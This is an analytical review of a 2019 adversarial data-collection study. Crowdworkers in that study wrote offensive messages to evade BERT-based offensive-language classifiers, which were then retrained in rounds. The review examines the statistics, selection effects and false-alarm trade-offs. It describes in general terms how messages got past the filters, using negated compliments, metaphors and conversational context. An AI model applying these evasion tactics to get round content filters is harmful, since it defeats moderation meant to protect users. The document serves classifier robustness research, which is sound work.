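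Practice may have had this effect in a later study of hate speech, *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020). The researchers had 20 trained annotators write hateful and harmless messages to fool a classifier, and retrained it after each round. The share of messages that fooled the classifier fell from 54.7% in the first round to 34.3% in the second and 27.8% in the third, then stayed at 27.7% in the fourth. The researchers think these figures may understate the classifier's improvement, because the annotators became more skilled and wrote harder messages. This could explain why the rate stopped falling in the fourth round even if the classifier was still improving. But the instructions also changed between rounds. In the third, for example, annotators began to base their messages on real hateful content, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the change was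 due to practice.

From round 2 on, workers also had to fool A0, but this requirement hardly affected the pass rates. Without it, the rates would have been about 31.7% in round 2 and 19.1% in round 3.

Wrong labels could matter more. A message that gets past the classifier counts as a success even if only its writer would find it offensive. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) measured how much difference checking labels makes in natural language inference, where a model decides whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. Crowdworkers wrote statements to fool the model, and other people checked the labels of those that succeeded. Emily Dinan and Jason Weston worked on both papers.

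| Round | Model errors before checking | Model errors after checking | Share of errors not confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.7% | 18.3% | 38% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 8.1% | 51% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 8.6% | 51% |

The share of apparent successes that failed the check rose as the model improved, which fits the earlier calculation of how wrong labels build up from round to round. If the same happened with offensive messages, the true pass rates in 2019 were lower than the reported ones and fell more steeply. The size of the effect could be quite different, though, because people may find it easier to agree on whether a message is insulting than on a fine point of logic.

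Nie and colleagues also point out that an error rate measures a model's quality only "assuming constant annotator quality and context-difficulty". Their third round added passages from news, fiction and other sources. The error rate before checking rose slightly overall, but on Wikipedia passages, the only kind used in the earlier rounds, it fell to 14.8%. Moving from single messages to conversations is a bigger change than adding new kinds of passage, so the higher score in the multi-turn round is no reason to think A3 was worse than A2 at judging single messages.

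The 2019 study also had no group of workers who kept attacking only A0 while others faced A1 and A2. Their scores would have shown how much practice, tiredness and changes of personnel mattered when the classifier stayed the same. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) included such a group in a 20-round study of language inference. It found that workers' success rate stayed roughly constant against the unchanged model but fell against the model that researchers kept retraining.

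## How did the messages that got through differ from ordinary offensive messages?

The messages that got past A0 contained much less swearing and bullying than offensive messages written on request, and probably more negation. Dinan and colleagues also describe a shift over the rounds towards messages that a reader can only understand with world knowledge or a grasp of figurative language. The evidence for this shift is weaker, partly because they looked closely only at round 1 and partly because of how the protocol selects messages.

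### Explicit and implicit offence

Waseem, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Abuse*, call language explicitly abusive when it is "unambiguous in its potential to be abusive", for instance because it contains a slur. Implicit abuse does not look like abuse at first sight. One of their examples is a gushing compliment on someone's intelligence. It was a sarcastic reply to a beauty contestant's poor answer, but a reader who didn't know this could take it as sincere. *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (2025) gives a milder example: "Someone of your background must find this task challenging."

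This definition is awkward to apply because it depends on what a reader finds obvious. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder (2021), in *Implicitly Abusive Language*, use a simpler test, in which abuse is implicit if no unambiguously abusive word conveys it. A program can therefore sort messages with a list of words. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) points out that linguists mean something different by "implicit". A threat like "I know where you live and I'm coming over" is quite direct, but it counts as implicit under the word test. Still, the word test is more useful here, because A0 seems to have relied heavily on words.

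A0 was trained on relatively few examples of offensive messages without offensive words. Wiegand and colleagues checked the abusive posts in eight public datasets against a list of abusive words. In the Wikipedia comments, the source of A0's training data, 76.7% of the abusive posts contained a listed word, the highest share of any dataset. The true share of explicit abuse is probably higher, because the list is incomplete.

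Dinan and colleagues looked for several kinds of language that might get past such a classifier, including negation. Wiegand and colleagues give the example "I'm not excited about your existence", which they translate as "I hate you". Perspective had made the opposite error in 2017, when it gave high toxicity scores to negated insults. Dinan and colleagues cite that result as a sign that classifiers struggle with negation, but their workers presumably exploited this weakness by negating something nice.

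Figurative language can also hide an insult. The adversarial data includes the phrase "snakes hiding in the grass", which contains no offensive words and is offensive only if the snakes are people. Other messages depend on facts the reader has to know. Dinan and colleagues give the example that many cultures consider eating cats offensive. They also looked for sarcasm, such as the compliment to the beauty contestant.

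### What the word counts show

Dinan and colleagues checked all the offensive messages against a public list of obscenities and other bad words. They also counted how many contained the word "not" and measured the messages' length in tokens, which are roughly words.

| Messages | Contain profanity | Contain "not" | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18.2% | 2.8% | 9.4 |
| Adversarial, round 1 | 2.6% | 5.8% | 10.3 |
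| Adversarial, round 2 | 1.5% | 5.5% | 9.0 |
| Adversarial, round 3 | 1.2% | 9.8% | 9.3 |

Profanity is seven times as common in the standard messages as in round 1. That difference accounts for 15.6 points of the 17-point gap between the standard messages and round 3. Between rounds 1 and 3, profanity fell from 26 messages in a thousand to 12. This later drop is probably more than chance (the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.2 to 2.6 points), but it amounts to 14 messages.

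The word "not" was about twice as common in round 1 as in the standard messages, stayed level in round 2, and then rose by 4.3 points in round 3 (interval 2.0 to 6.6). This rise is the clearest sign in the paper that the collected messages kept changing after round 1. But a handful of people could have produced the 43 extra messages, since a worker who discovers that negated compliments get through may write a lot of them.

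Counting "not" is also a crude way to measure negation. It misses "never" and "nobody", and perhaps contractions such as "don't", and it includes messages where the "not" has nothing to do with the offence. The rate of negation was about four times as high when human readers judged it. But both rates roughly doubled between the standard messages and round 1, so the count may be a fair guide to the trend.

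### What people found in 200 messages

Counting words can't identify metaphors, so Dinan and colleagues relied on their blind annotation of 200 messages, 100 standard and 100 from round 1. A message could have several labels.

With 100 messages on each side, the sampling error is large. If the two shares are *p* and *q*, the standard error of the difference between them is

√((*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)) / 100)

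Negation rose from 12% to 23%, and the standard error of that difference is 5.3 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the 11-point difference, from about 1 point to 21. The last column of the table gives the same calculation for every label.

| Label | Standard | Round 1 | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity | 13% | 0% | −13 (−20 to −6) |
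| Other offending words, such as "idiot" | 12% | 5% | −7 (−15 to +1) |
| Negation | 12% | 23% | +11 (+1 to +21) |
| Figurative language | 11% | 19% | +8 (−2 to +18) |
| World knowledge needed | 8% | 14% | +6 (−3 to +15) |
| Sarcasm | 3% | 6% | +3 (−3 to +9) |
| Bullying | 60% | 28% | −32 (−45 to −19) |
| Targets a protected class | 16% | 25% | +9 (−2 to +20) |
| Targets a non-protected class | 18% | 16% | −2 (−12 to +8) |
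| Sexual | 8% | 14% | +6 (−3 to +15) |
| Violent | 10% | 15% | +5 (−4 to +14) |

The falls in profanity and bullying are far too big to be chance. The difference in negation is borderline on these figures alone, and it falls just short of the usual significance threshold (*p* ≈ 0.06) in a stricter test that corrects for the small numbers. The word counts make the evidence more convincing, because they cover 4,000 messages and show a difference in the same direction.

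The other differences could each be due to chance. Figurative language, world knowledge and sarcasm all increased, as Dinan and colleagues expected, and three increases are more persuasive than one. But the three aren't independent, since one sarcastic metaphor could count towards two or even all of them. A larger sample would have helped a good deal. The researchers would have needed about 300 messages from each collection to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise in figurative language from 11% to 19%, and they had 3,000 standard messages and 1,000 from round 1 to draw from.

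Labeling a message as figurative or as needing world knowledge also depends on judgment. Waseem and colleagues note that annotators find implicit abuse considerably harder to label than explicit abuse, and Dinan and colleagues don't report how closely their annotators agreed on these labels.

The table's six language labels, from profanity to sarcasm, add up to 67 for the 100 round 1 messages, so at least 33 messages had none of them, though the paper does not discuss this. These messages got past A0 with no swearing, no word like "idiot", no negation, no figure of speech and no sarcasm, and took no special knowledge to understand. Some were presumably rude or intrusive remarks in ordinary words, and others may have been messages that few people besides the writer would find offensive. In either case, a worker didn't have to be especially subtle to fool A0.

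The messages may also differ from the implicit abuse that people post unprompted. Wiegand and colleagues examined 2,500 posts from five datasets that contained no word on their list. On average, 15.0% of these posts depicted a group as criminals or wrongdoers, 12.4% expressed some other stereotype, 1.8% used euphemisms, which are typically negations, and 0.4% used sarcasm. The categories don't match those of the 2019 study, and Wiegand and colleagues couldn't classify nearly a quarter of the posts. But negation and sarcasm look more common among people trying to beat a classifier than among people being abusive online.

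### How much of the difference comes from the filter?

The adversarial data contains only messages that A0 marked as safe, and a classifier like A0 seldom marks a message with a swear word as safe. Piedras and colleagues tested Perspective on 18 harmless comments that contained swear words, such as a person might write after getting a job, and it rated all 18 as toxic. Perspective is a different classifier, but A0 had also learned from online comments, where swearing and abuse tend to go together.

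The adversarial data would therefore contain little profanity even if the workers had paid no attention to A0. Suppose that in round 1 they had written exactly the same kind of message as the workers on the standard task. Then 18.2% of their messages would have contained profanity. A0 caught 58% of the offensive messages in the standard test, so it would have passed 42%. If it caught 94% of the profane ones, the share of profanity among the messages that got through would have been

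0.182 × 0.06 / 0.42 = 2.6%

Dinan and colleagues report this figure for round 1. The 94% was chosen to make the numbers match, and nobody has published the real rate, but it is not outlandish for a classifier trained mainly on explicit abuse. The missing profanity alone is therefore not evidence that workers changed how they wrote.

The filter could also have raised the share of subtler messages. If A0 had passed every standard message containing a negation, negation would have gone from 12% of all messages to 12/42, or 29%, of those that got through. The corresponding maximum is 26% for figurative language, 19% for world knowledge and 7% for sarcasm. The shares observed in round 1 are all below these limits. For the filter alone to explain the increases, A0 would have had to miss between 73% and 84% of messages of these kinds, which is quite possible given that it missed 42% of standard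 messages overall.

However, workers did change what they wrote. A0 flagged 58% of the standard test messages but only 25.7% of the attempts in round 1. The second figure includes attempts that never reached the dataset, so the filter can't have caused the drop. Workers may have turned to metaphor or just stopped swearing, but it is hard to tell which without the rejected attempts.

A fairer comparison would be between the round 1 messages and the standard messages that A0 also marks as safe. Any remaining difference would come from the writers, not the filter. This wouldn't be hard to do, since both collections are public and a researcher could train a close copy of A0 on the Wikipedia comments.

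### Did the messages become subtler from round to round?

According to Dinan and colleagues, later rounds contain less profanity and more negation because workers "have to find more sophisticated language" to beat the classifier. Their word counts show slightly less profanity and, in round 3, more negation. A0's flag rate also fell in round 3, which suggests that workers were moving further from the kind of message A0 could detect. But the human annotation stops at round 1, so there are no figures for metaphor, sarcasm or world knowledge in the rounds where the classifiers had become hard to beat.

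The messages also didn't get longer. They averaged 10.3 tokens in round 1 and 9.3 in round 3, almost the same as the standard messages. This doesn't support the idea that workers needed increasingly elaborate messages, but it doesn't refute it either, because an insult can be both short and clever.

Workers could have beaten the newer classifiers without being any subtler, perhaps by switching to topics missing from the earlier rounds or drifting towards remarks that fewer people would find offensive. Telling these explanations apart would take human readers. The project page by Dinan and colleagues gives commands that load each round separately, so anyone could repeat the annotation for rounds 2 and 3, but no one seems to have published such a study. The two Google studies that used the release in 2023 treated the three rounds as a single dataset.

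Those studies give some idea of how hard the messages are for models that weren't used to select them. Mozes and colleagues used PaLM 62B, a language model with 62 billion parameters. They first put at most a dozen labelled examples in its prompt, then trained a short prompt on larger samples while leaving the model unchanged.

| Labelled examples | F1, standard messages | F1, adversarial messages |
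|---|---|---|
| 12 or fewer, in the prompt | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| 80, for training | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| 2,000, for training | 0.95 | 0.91 |

With few examples, PaLM did much worse on the adversarial messages than on the ordinary ones. This suggests that the adversarial messages were harder in general, not just for A0 and its successors. With 2,000 examples, the gap shrank from 22 points to 4.

Model size doesn't seem to have been essential either. In *Gradient-Based Automated Iterative Recovery for Parameter-Efficient Tuning*, even the smallest model did nearly as well on the adversarial data (an average precision of 0.91) as on the standard data (0.92). It would probably have done distinctly worse on the adversarial messages if most of them had required world knowledge or an understanding of metaphor. Models seem instead to have needed to learn what counted as "not ok" in this dataset, and could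 then detect it fairly easily. The small talk in the safe class may also have narrowed the gap, since it is easy to recognise.

### Can current language models detect implicit offence?

Researchers still treat implicit offence as the harder problem. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes current models as relatively good at flagging explicit hate speech and much worse when the hostility is veiled. *RAGing Against Misogyny* (October 2026) still uses the definition by Waseem and colleagues. Much like the 2019 paper, it explains that implicit offence is difficult because the reader has to infer something the message does not state, often from background knowledge.

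Some recent scores for classifying hate speech look poor. *SMARTER* (2025) gave commercial language models a few labelled examples and tested them on sorting posts into explicit hate, implicit hate and neither. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5-chat scored between 0.54 and 0.65, and the older GPT-4.1 between 0.58 and 0.67, over three runs with different random seeds. When the task was to identify which of six kinds of implicit hate a post contained, GPT-5-chat scored between 0.29 and 0.51.

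These figures shouldn't be compared with the F1 scores from 2019. A model that recognises a post as hateful but labels it explicit instead of implicit is wrong on the three-way task, but would be right if the only choices were offensive and safe. The six-way task doesn't test whether a model can spot hate, and human annotators would probably disagree on some of the answers. The variation between runs also suggests that the results depended a good deal on the examples in the prompt.

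Metaphors like "snakes hiding in the grass" still cause trouble. Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sheep's Skin, Wolf's Deeds*, found that even ShieldGemma and LlamaGuard, two models built to screen out harmful text, often classified metaphorical hate speech as harmless. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Go To Extremes*, reported that language models were also too sensitive when looking for implicit hate, flagging harmless remarks, and that their confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. A model may make both kinds of error because it reacts more to the mention of a group than to what the message means.

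*Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* proposes supplying the missing knowledge by having a language model write background information about a post, which the classifier receives along with the post. But more information does not always help. *RAGing Against Misogyny* cites a 2022 finding that the people and things named in a post can make explicit hate easier to detect and implicit hate harder to detect.

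The published tests also use older models. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (August 2026) includes insinuations such as a remark that a woman who won a quick promotion must know how to "communicate with male bosses". It compares the language models GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3, and different models did best on different datasets. These three models and GPT-5-chat are much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026, so the scores probably understate how well a classifier could now do.

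## Did retraining make the classifier harder to fool?

Retraining helped a good deal against messages like those the workers had written. A3, which Dinan and colleagues trained on all three rounds of adversarial data, caught 65% of the offensive messages in the adversarial tests, while S3, trained on the same amount of standard data, caught 29%. But A3 also flagged about three times as many safe messages as S3, and its test messages came from the same rounds as its training data. Both probably make A3 look harder to fool than it was.

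### The single-turn results

The scores in this table are percentages from the paper. The row for safe messages is calculated from the paper's precision and recall figures, as explained below.

| | A0 | S1 | S2 | S3 | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, adversarial round 1 | 0 | 38 | 61 | 58 | 70 | 81 | 86 |
| Recall, adversarial round 2 | 0 | 6 | 17 | 20 | 0 | 57 | 59 |
| Recall, adversarial round 3 | 0 | 7 | 10 | 8 | 22 | 0 | 50 |
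| F1, all adversarial rounds | 0 | 27.4 | 41.7 | 41.8 | 40.6 | 55.5 | 67.6 |
| Recall, standard test | 58.0 | 76.3 | 83.7 | 85.3 | 85.3 | 89.0 | 91.7 |
| F1, standard test | 68.1 | 83.3 | 85.8 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 85.3 | 83.7 |
| Safe messages flagged, of 2,700 | 37 | 21 | 34 | 26 | 61 | 59 | 82 |
| Precision, Wikipedia comments | 85.3 | 81.2 | 78.4 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 73.3 | 71.4 |
| Recall, Wikipedia comments | 81.5 | 80.0 | 84.1 | 82.0 | 84.3 | 85.4 | 86.1 |
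| F1, Wikipedia comments | 83.4 | 80.6 | 81.1 | 82.1 | 81.3 | 78.9 | 78.0 |

A3's recall is 28, 39 and 42 percentage points higher than S3's in adversarial rounds 1, 2 and 3. Each round's test has only 100 offensive messages, so A3's true recall in round 3, measured at 50%, could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 60%. But its lead over S3 is too large to be chance. Even in round 1, where the lead is smallest, the 95% confidence interval is about 16 to 40 points.

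S3's recall drops from 58% in round 1 to 8% in round 3. Dinan and colleagues call the sharp fall in the standard classifiers' scores after round 1 "a clear indication" that a classifier must train on adversarial data to resist attack. That conclusion is a bit hasty, because a round 3 message reached the test only if A2 had missed it. A2, the stronger classifier, had probably caught most of the messages that S3 could have recognised, so S3 was likely to do badly on the rest.

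### Why some scores are zero

Every zero in the table belongs to a classifier that workers had to fool in that round. They had to fool A0 in all three rounds, A1 in round 2 and A2 in round 3, so these classifiers would score zero on the messages from those rounds however good the classifiers were.

The zeros make the progress from one classifier to the next look steadier than it was. Over all three rounds, F1 rises from 55.5 for A2 to 67.6 for A3, but A2's figure includes a round in which it could only score zero. On rounds 1 and 2 alone, the published figures give an F1 of 72.3 for A2 and 70.7 for A3, so the whole gain comes from round 3. In those first two rounds, A3 caught seven more of the 200 offensive messages than A2 did, but wrongly flagged 21 more of the 1,800 safe ones.

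The step from A1 to A2 looks better. In round 1, which A1 had also trained on, recall rose from 70% to 81% while false alarms fell from 25 to 24. A gain of eleven messages out of 100 could still be chance, but it didn't come from flagging more of everything.

Some of the rise from 0% to 50% in round 3 would probably have happened without A3's new training data. Training a neural network involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, and some of the round 3 messages may have got past A2 only because of the particular choices made in its training. If the researchers had trained A2 again on the same data, the new copy would probably have caught a few of those messages.

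*Beat the AI* (2020) measured this effect in reading comprehension. Workers wrote questions that a model answered wrongly, so the model scored zero on them. The researchers then retrained each of three models ten times on its original data, changing only the random seed. On average, the copies got between 11% and 20% of the questions exactly right. BERT averaged 19% on the test questions, and 37% when the researchers trained it on 10,000 of the adversarial questions.

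If the same holds for offensive messages, a fresh copy of A2 would catch 10 to 20 of the 100 messages in the round 3 test, and the new training data would account for 30 to 40 of A3's 50 points. The comparison is loose because finding an exact answer in a passage is a different task from choosing between two labels, but 10% or 20% is still a better baseline for A3 than zero.

The zeros are also a poor measure of how hard each round's messages are. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied the language-inference data that Nie and colleagues had collected in the same way. In the second and third rounds, most models scored at about chance, but the model that workers had attacked scored markedly below chance. They recommend testing a wide range of models and not judging difficulty by the one under attack.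 S3's scores are a better measure here than those of A0, A1 or A2 because no worker attacked S3. They aren't a neutral measure, since S3 has the same BERT design as the others and was trained on the same Wikipedia comments.

### What A1 caught in round 3

A1's 22% in round 3, on messages that A2 had missed, looks odd, because A2 had all of A1's training data and more.

A2 may have forgotten something, even though its training data still included the earlier data. But it did better than A1 on both the round 1 test and the standard test, so it can't have forgotten much in general.

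The selection of test messages offers a simpler explanation. The round 3 test consists entirely of A2's failures, and another classifier of similar ability will fail on a somewhat different set of messages. Workers also saw A2's verdicts but not A1's, so they could learn A2's weaknesses. A1's 22% is only slightly above what the retrained copies achieved in *Beat the AI*, and those copies had learned nothing extra. A researcher could test this explanation by training several copies of A2 and running them on the same 100 messages. If they caught about 20 each, selection would be enough to explain A1's result, but if they caught almost none, forgetting would be more likely.

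A platform might do better to run both classifiers. If A1 had also screened the messages in round 3, the pass rate would have fallen from 18.3% to about 14%, but A1's false alarms would have been added to A2's. Workers would have adapted to the pair, so A1 could have lowered the rate by at most this much. As a related defence, Nie and colleagues trained several models with different random seeds in their later rounds and picked one at random for each turn, so that workers couldn't exploit the quirks of a single model.

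A1's result in round 3 gives the fairest comparison between the two ways of collecting data. Neither A1 nor S1 had trained on that round or been used to select its messages, and each had learned from 800 new offensive messages. A1 caught 22 and S1 caught 7. The difference is probably not due to chance (the 95% interval runs from about 5 to 25 points). The selection should, if anything, have hurt A1 more, because A2 had learned from all of A1's data. Training on messages written against A0 seems to have helped A1 catch attacks written two rounds later. However, some of A1's lead comes from flagging messages more readily, as the false alarms will show.

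### Familiar rounds and familiar writers

A3 had no such test on unfamiliar attacks, since it had trained on part of every round. The test messages were new to it, but they may have used tricks it had seen in training. If several workers in round 3 had discovered the same kind of backhanded compliment, examples would probably have ended up in both the training and test sets.

The same people may also have written messages for both the training and test sets, since the paper reports no separation of workers. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) fine-tuned BERT-base, the network behind A3, on three crowdsourced datasets and tested it on examples from people whose work was not in the training data. On a set of about 5,500 science questions, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than with a random split. On the other two datasets, it was lower in only about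 half of the cases. The largest dataset, with over 400,000 examples, was affected least. The 2019 adversarial dataset is small, which is a reason for concern, but judging offence is a different task from answering science questions.

Vidgen and colleagues found a similar problem in their hate-speech data. In the second round, their classifier scored well when the same annotators' work appeared in both the training and test data, but its performance "dropped substantially" when they held some annotators out of the training data. They then made sure that about half of each test set came from annotators whose work was not in the training data.

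For language inference, Nie and colleagues also reserved some writers for the test. After training on all three rounds, BERT correctly classified 50.5% of the whole test and 46.3% of the reserved writers' examples. Before any adversarial training, the scores were 19.8% and 19.9%, so the reserved writers' examples weren't simply harder, and BERT had apparently learned something about the other writers' habits.

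A four-point effect would only slightly reduce A3's lead over S3. Even a 23-point effect, the worst case Geva and colleagues found, wouldn't close the gap in rounds 2 and 3, though it would nearly close it in round 1.

The lack of a fourth single-turn round is a more serious problem. The falling worker scores are direct evidence about A1 and A2, but nobody tried to fool A3 with single messages. The only workers who tried to fool it wrote replies within a conversation, which is a different task.

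The language-inference study gives some idea of how well earlier rounds prepare a model for later ones. BERT was attacked only in the study's first round. Its accuracy afterwards was as follows (guessing would score about 33%).

| BERT's adversarial training data | Round 2 test | Round 3 test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| Round 1 | 32.6% | 29.3% |
| Rounds 1 and 2 | 45.2% | 33.4% |
| Rounds 1, 2 and 3 | 49.0% | 46.1% |

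Most of the improvement on each round came from training on that round's own data. The later rounds were also harder, since workers were attacking a stronger model, and the researchers collected more data in each round. Still, the table gives good reason not to treat A3's 50% in round 3 as a forecast for round 4.

A forecast would also have to account for failed attacks. The adversarial tests contain only messages that had already fooled a classifier, so recall on them is much lower than the share of attacks a classifier would stop. A2 scored zero on the round 3 test but flagged 81% of what workers submitted in that round. If A3 had screened the same submissions and caught everything A2 caught plus half of the rest, about 9% would have got through. People attacking A3 itself would have got more through, because they could have adjusted to its decisions.

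Nie and colleagues used at least 1,000 test examples in each round. With 1,000 messages, the interval around a recall of 50% shrinks from ten points either side to about three. The 2019 paper also doesn't report how much the single-turn classifiers' scores varied between training runs. For the multi-turn task, it gives averages over five runs, and the BERT classifiers' F1 scores had standard deviations of 1.3 to 2.5 points. Small differences in the single-turn table, such as A2's 72.3 against A3's 70.7 on the first two rounds, are therefore very weak evidence that one classifier is better than another.

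### How many safe messages did A3 flag?

The paper reports precision and recall but not the number of false alarms, which can be calculated from them. On the standard test, A3 caught 275 of the 300 offensive messages with a precision of 77.03%. It must have flagged 275 / 0.7703 = 357 messages, so 82 of them were safe. The same calculation gives 26 false alarms for S3 and 37 for A0. A3 flagged 3.0% of the safe messages, S3 1.0% and A0 1.4%.

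On the adversarial tests, A3 wrongly flagged 34 safe messages in round 1, 31 in round 2 and 17 in round 3, the same counts as on the three parts of the standard test. The other classifiers' counts also match wherever they can be calculated from the published figures. The two tests almost certainly contain the same safe messages, in which case one false-alarm rate applies to both.

The appendix's results for all adversarial rounds list precision as 46.0 for A2 and 65.0 for A3, with no row for recall. These figures are actually the two classifiers' average recalls: (81 + 57 + 0) / 3 = 46 and (86 + 59 + 50) / 3 = 65. They can't also be the precisions, because F1 would then be 46.0 and 65.0, whereas the paper reports 55.5 and 67.6. The correct precision is about 70% for both. Comparing the printed 65.0 with S3's 76.8 would make A3's loss of precision look nearly twice as large as it was.

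The false alarms also explain A3's disappointing F1 on the standard test. Its F1 was lower than A2's because it flagged 23 more safe messages while catching only eight more offensive ones. Dinan and colleagues suggest instead that A3 failed to improve there because it was "too optimized for adversarial tasks", but A3 caught more of the ordinary offensive messages than any other classifier, including S3, which had trained on messages of that kind.

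On Wikipedia comments, precision fell from 85.3% for A0 to 71.4% for A3, while recall rose from 81.5% to 86.1%. For every 100 offensive comments in the test, A0 caught about 82 and wrongly flagged 14 safe ones, while A3 caught 86 and wrongly flagged 35. A3 therefore raised between four and five extra false alarms for each extra offensive comment it caught. That trade is easier to accept in a chatbot, which can offer another reply when it drops a harmless one, than on a forum, where deleting harmless comments will annoy the people who wrote them.

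### Why attacking from one side leads to more flagging

Each message that fooled the classifier in the break-it phase trained the next classifier to flag something it would otherwise have passed. The safe messages in the training data had the opposite effect, but none had been selected for being wrongly flagged. A classifier could therefore learn that "I'd have a better conversation with the cheese" is offensive without learning that "I'd have a better sandwich with the cheese" is fine. Harmless messages mislabeled as offensive, which easily get past the classifier, would also have trained it to flag more messages.

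The standard data also contained only offensive messages and small talk, but it didn't have this effect. S3 flagged fewer safe messages than A0. Many of the standard messages were openly rude, so a classifier could learn to catch them without starting to flag ordinary remarks.

The final bias probably contributed as well, because the researchers tuned it for the best F1 on adversarial messages for the A classifiers and on standard ones for the S classifiers. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved a simple rule for this situation. If a classifier's probabilities are accurate, it gets the best F1 by flagging every message whose probability of being offensive is at least half that best F1:

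threshold = F1 / 2

Harder messages lower the best possible F1, and so lower the threshold. If the validation scores were close to the test scores, S3's threshold would be about 44% (half of 88.0) and A3's about 34% (half of 67.6). A message with a 40% probability of being offensive would then get past S3 but not A3. Neural networks' probabilities are often inaccurate, so the real thresholds may have been quite different. Tuning on harder messages should still tend to make a classifier flag more.

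An experiment with automatic attacks shows the effect of a one-sided attack more directly. *TaeBench* (Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues, 2024) used programs to edit toxic comments until a detector failed to flag them, then trained detectors on the results. It also edited harmless comments until a detector flagged them. The table gives the error rates for detoxify, a publicly available toxicity detector, on edited comments held out for testing.

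| Extra training data for detoxify | Toxic comments missed | Harmless comments flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.3% | 1.6% |
| Edited toxic comments only | 23.3% | 23.0% |
| Balanced mix of edited toxic and harmless comments | 22.9% | 4.0% |

Training on toxic comments alone made detoxify much harder to fool, but it then flagged nearly a quarter of the harmless comments. Adding harmless comments to the training data removed most of these false alarms and left detoxify just as hard to fool. A second detector also stayed nearly as hard to fool when the researchers balanced the data. After training on toxic comments alone, detoxify's F1 on ordinary comments fell only from 84.0 to 82.8, so an ordinary test would hardly have revealed the false alarms. The 2019 test may miss a similar problem, because all of its safe messages are friendly small talk.

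Vidgen and colleagues built the correction into their protocol for annotators. From the second round on, annotators created half of the entries by slightly editing other entries to reverse the label. For instance, an annotator might turn an attack on a minority into a complaint about the local council. Since most of the words were the same, the classifier had to learn what made the original hateful.

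### How much of A3's lead comes from flagging more?

The best way to find out would be to lower S3's threshold until it also flagged 82 of the 2,700 safe messages, and then count the offensive ones it caught. The paper doesn't include this comparison, but a rough estimate is possible if we assume that the classifier's scores for safe and offensive messages follow two bell curves of equal width. Lowering the threshold then moves it the same number of standard deviations along both curves. Going from 26 false alarms to 82 is a move of 0.46 standard deviations along the safe curve, and moving the same distance along the offensive curve gives S3's estimated recall at the lower threshold.

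| Test | S3 | S3 with 82 false alarms (estimate) | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial round 1 | 58% | 75% | 86% |
| Adversarial round 2 | 20% | 35% | 59% |
| Adversarial round 3 | 8% | 17% | 50% |
| Standard | 85% | 93% | 92% |

On this estimate, S3 would catch about 127 of the 300 adversarial messages instead of 86, while A3 caught 195. A3's greater tendency to flag messages would account for nearly two fifths of its lead over S3. The rest, about 23 points of recall, would come from distinguishing this kind of offensive message from small talk more accurately. The estimate assumes bell curves for convenience, which is unrealistic, especially for messages that other classifiers had already filtered, so the tendency to flag could account for a much larger or smaller share of the lead.

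A3's advantage on the standard test disappears. The same method suggests that A0 would catch about 90% of the offensive Wikipedia comments if it flagged as many safe ones as A3, which caught 86%. So A3 seems to have become better at recognising the workers' attacks, no better at recognising ordinary rude messages, and slightly worse at recognising offensive Wikipedia comments.

The estimate also weakens the comparison between A1 and S1 in round 3. If S1 raised as many false alarms as A1, it would catch about 14 of the 100 messages instead of 7. A1 caught 22, and a difference of eight messages could well be due to chance.

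A researcher could replace these estimates with real counts by training new copies of S3 and A3 and comparing them at the same false-alarm rate. New copies are needed because the project page by Dinan and colleagues has the data for every round but only one trained single-turn classifier.

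## What changes when a message is judged within its conversation?

In the fourth round, Dinan and colleagues showed each worker part of a ConvAI2 conversation and asked for an offensive reply that both A0 and A3 would pass. Scoring worked as before, with a new conversation for each point. The researchers kept 3,000 replies, as many as in the three earlier rounds combined, and again added nine safe replies from ConvAI2 for every offensive one.

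A0 and A3 take only the reply as input, so workers could rely on the rest of the conversation to make it offensive. In one of the paper's examples, someone in a conversation about cooking says "i love to read more though", and the worker replies "reading the menu doesnt count". In another, someone mentions working at a gas station, and the worker replies "i need to follow my dream to not work in a gas station". Both replies belittle the other person, but on its own the first is just a remark about menus. A classifier that flagged every such remark would also flag a lot of harmless conversation. Some of A3's failures in this round therefore came from missing information, and more training on single messages could not have fixed them.

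The replies were also shorter, averaging 36.6 characters against 45.7 in round 3. Dinan and colleagues explain this by saying that context lets people express something offensive more efficiently. That fits the menu example, but people may also write less when they answer someone than when they start from nothing. The researchers never collected offensive replies without a classifier to fool, so these replies have no baseline. The word "not" appeared in 4.9% of them, half as often as in round 3, perhaps because workers no longer needed negated compliments to get past the classifier.

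### Marking which words are the reply

To find out whether context helps, the researchers trained classifiers on the new data with and without the earlier turns. They also tried a version of BERT that distinguishes the reply from the conversation before it. Each word enters BERT as a vector, which is a sum:

input vector = word embedding + position embedding + segment embedding

The word embedding depends on the word, and the position embedding depends on its place in the text. The segment embedding has one value for all words in the context and another for all words in the reply, so "gas" in "i work at a gas station" has a different input vector from "gas" in the reply. Without segments, BERT has to infer which words to classify. BERT's developers had also used segment embeddings when training it to predict whether one passage actually followed another, so it had already learned something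 about comparing two passages.

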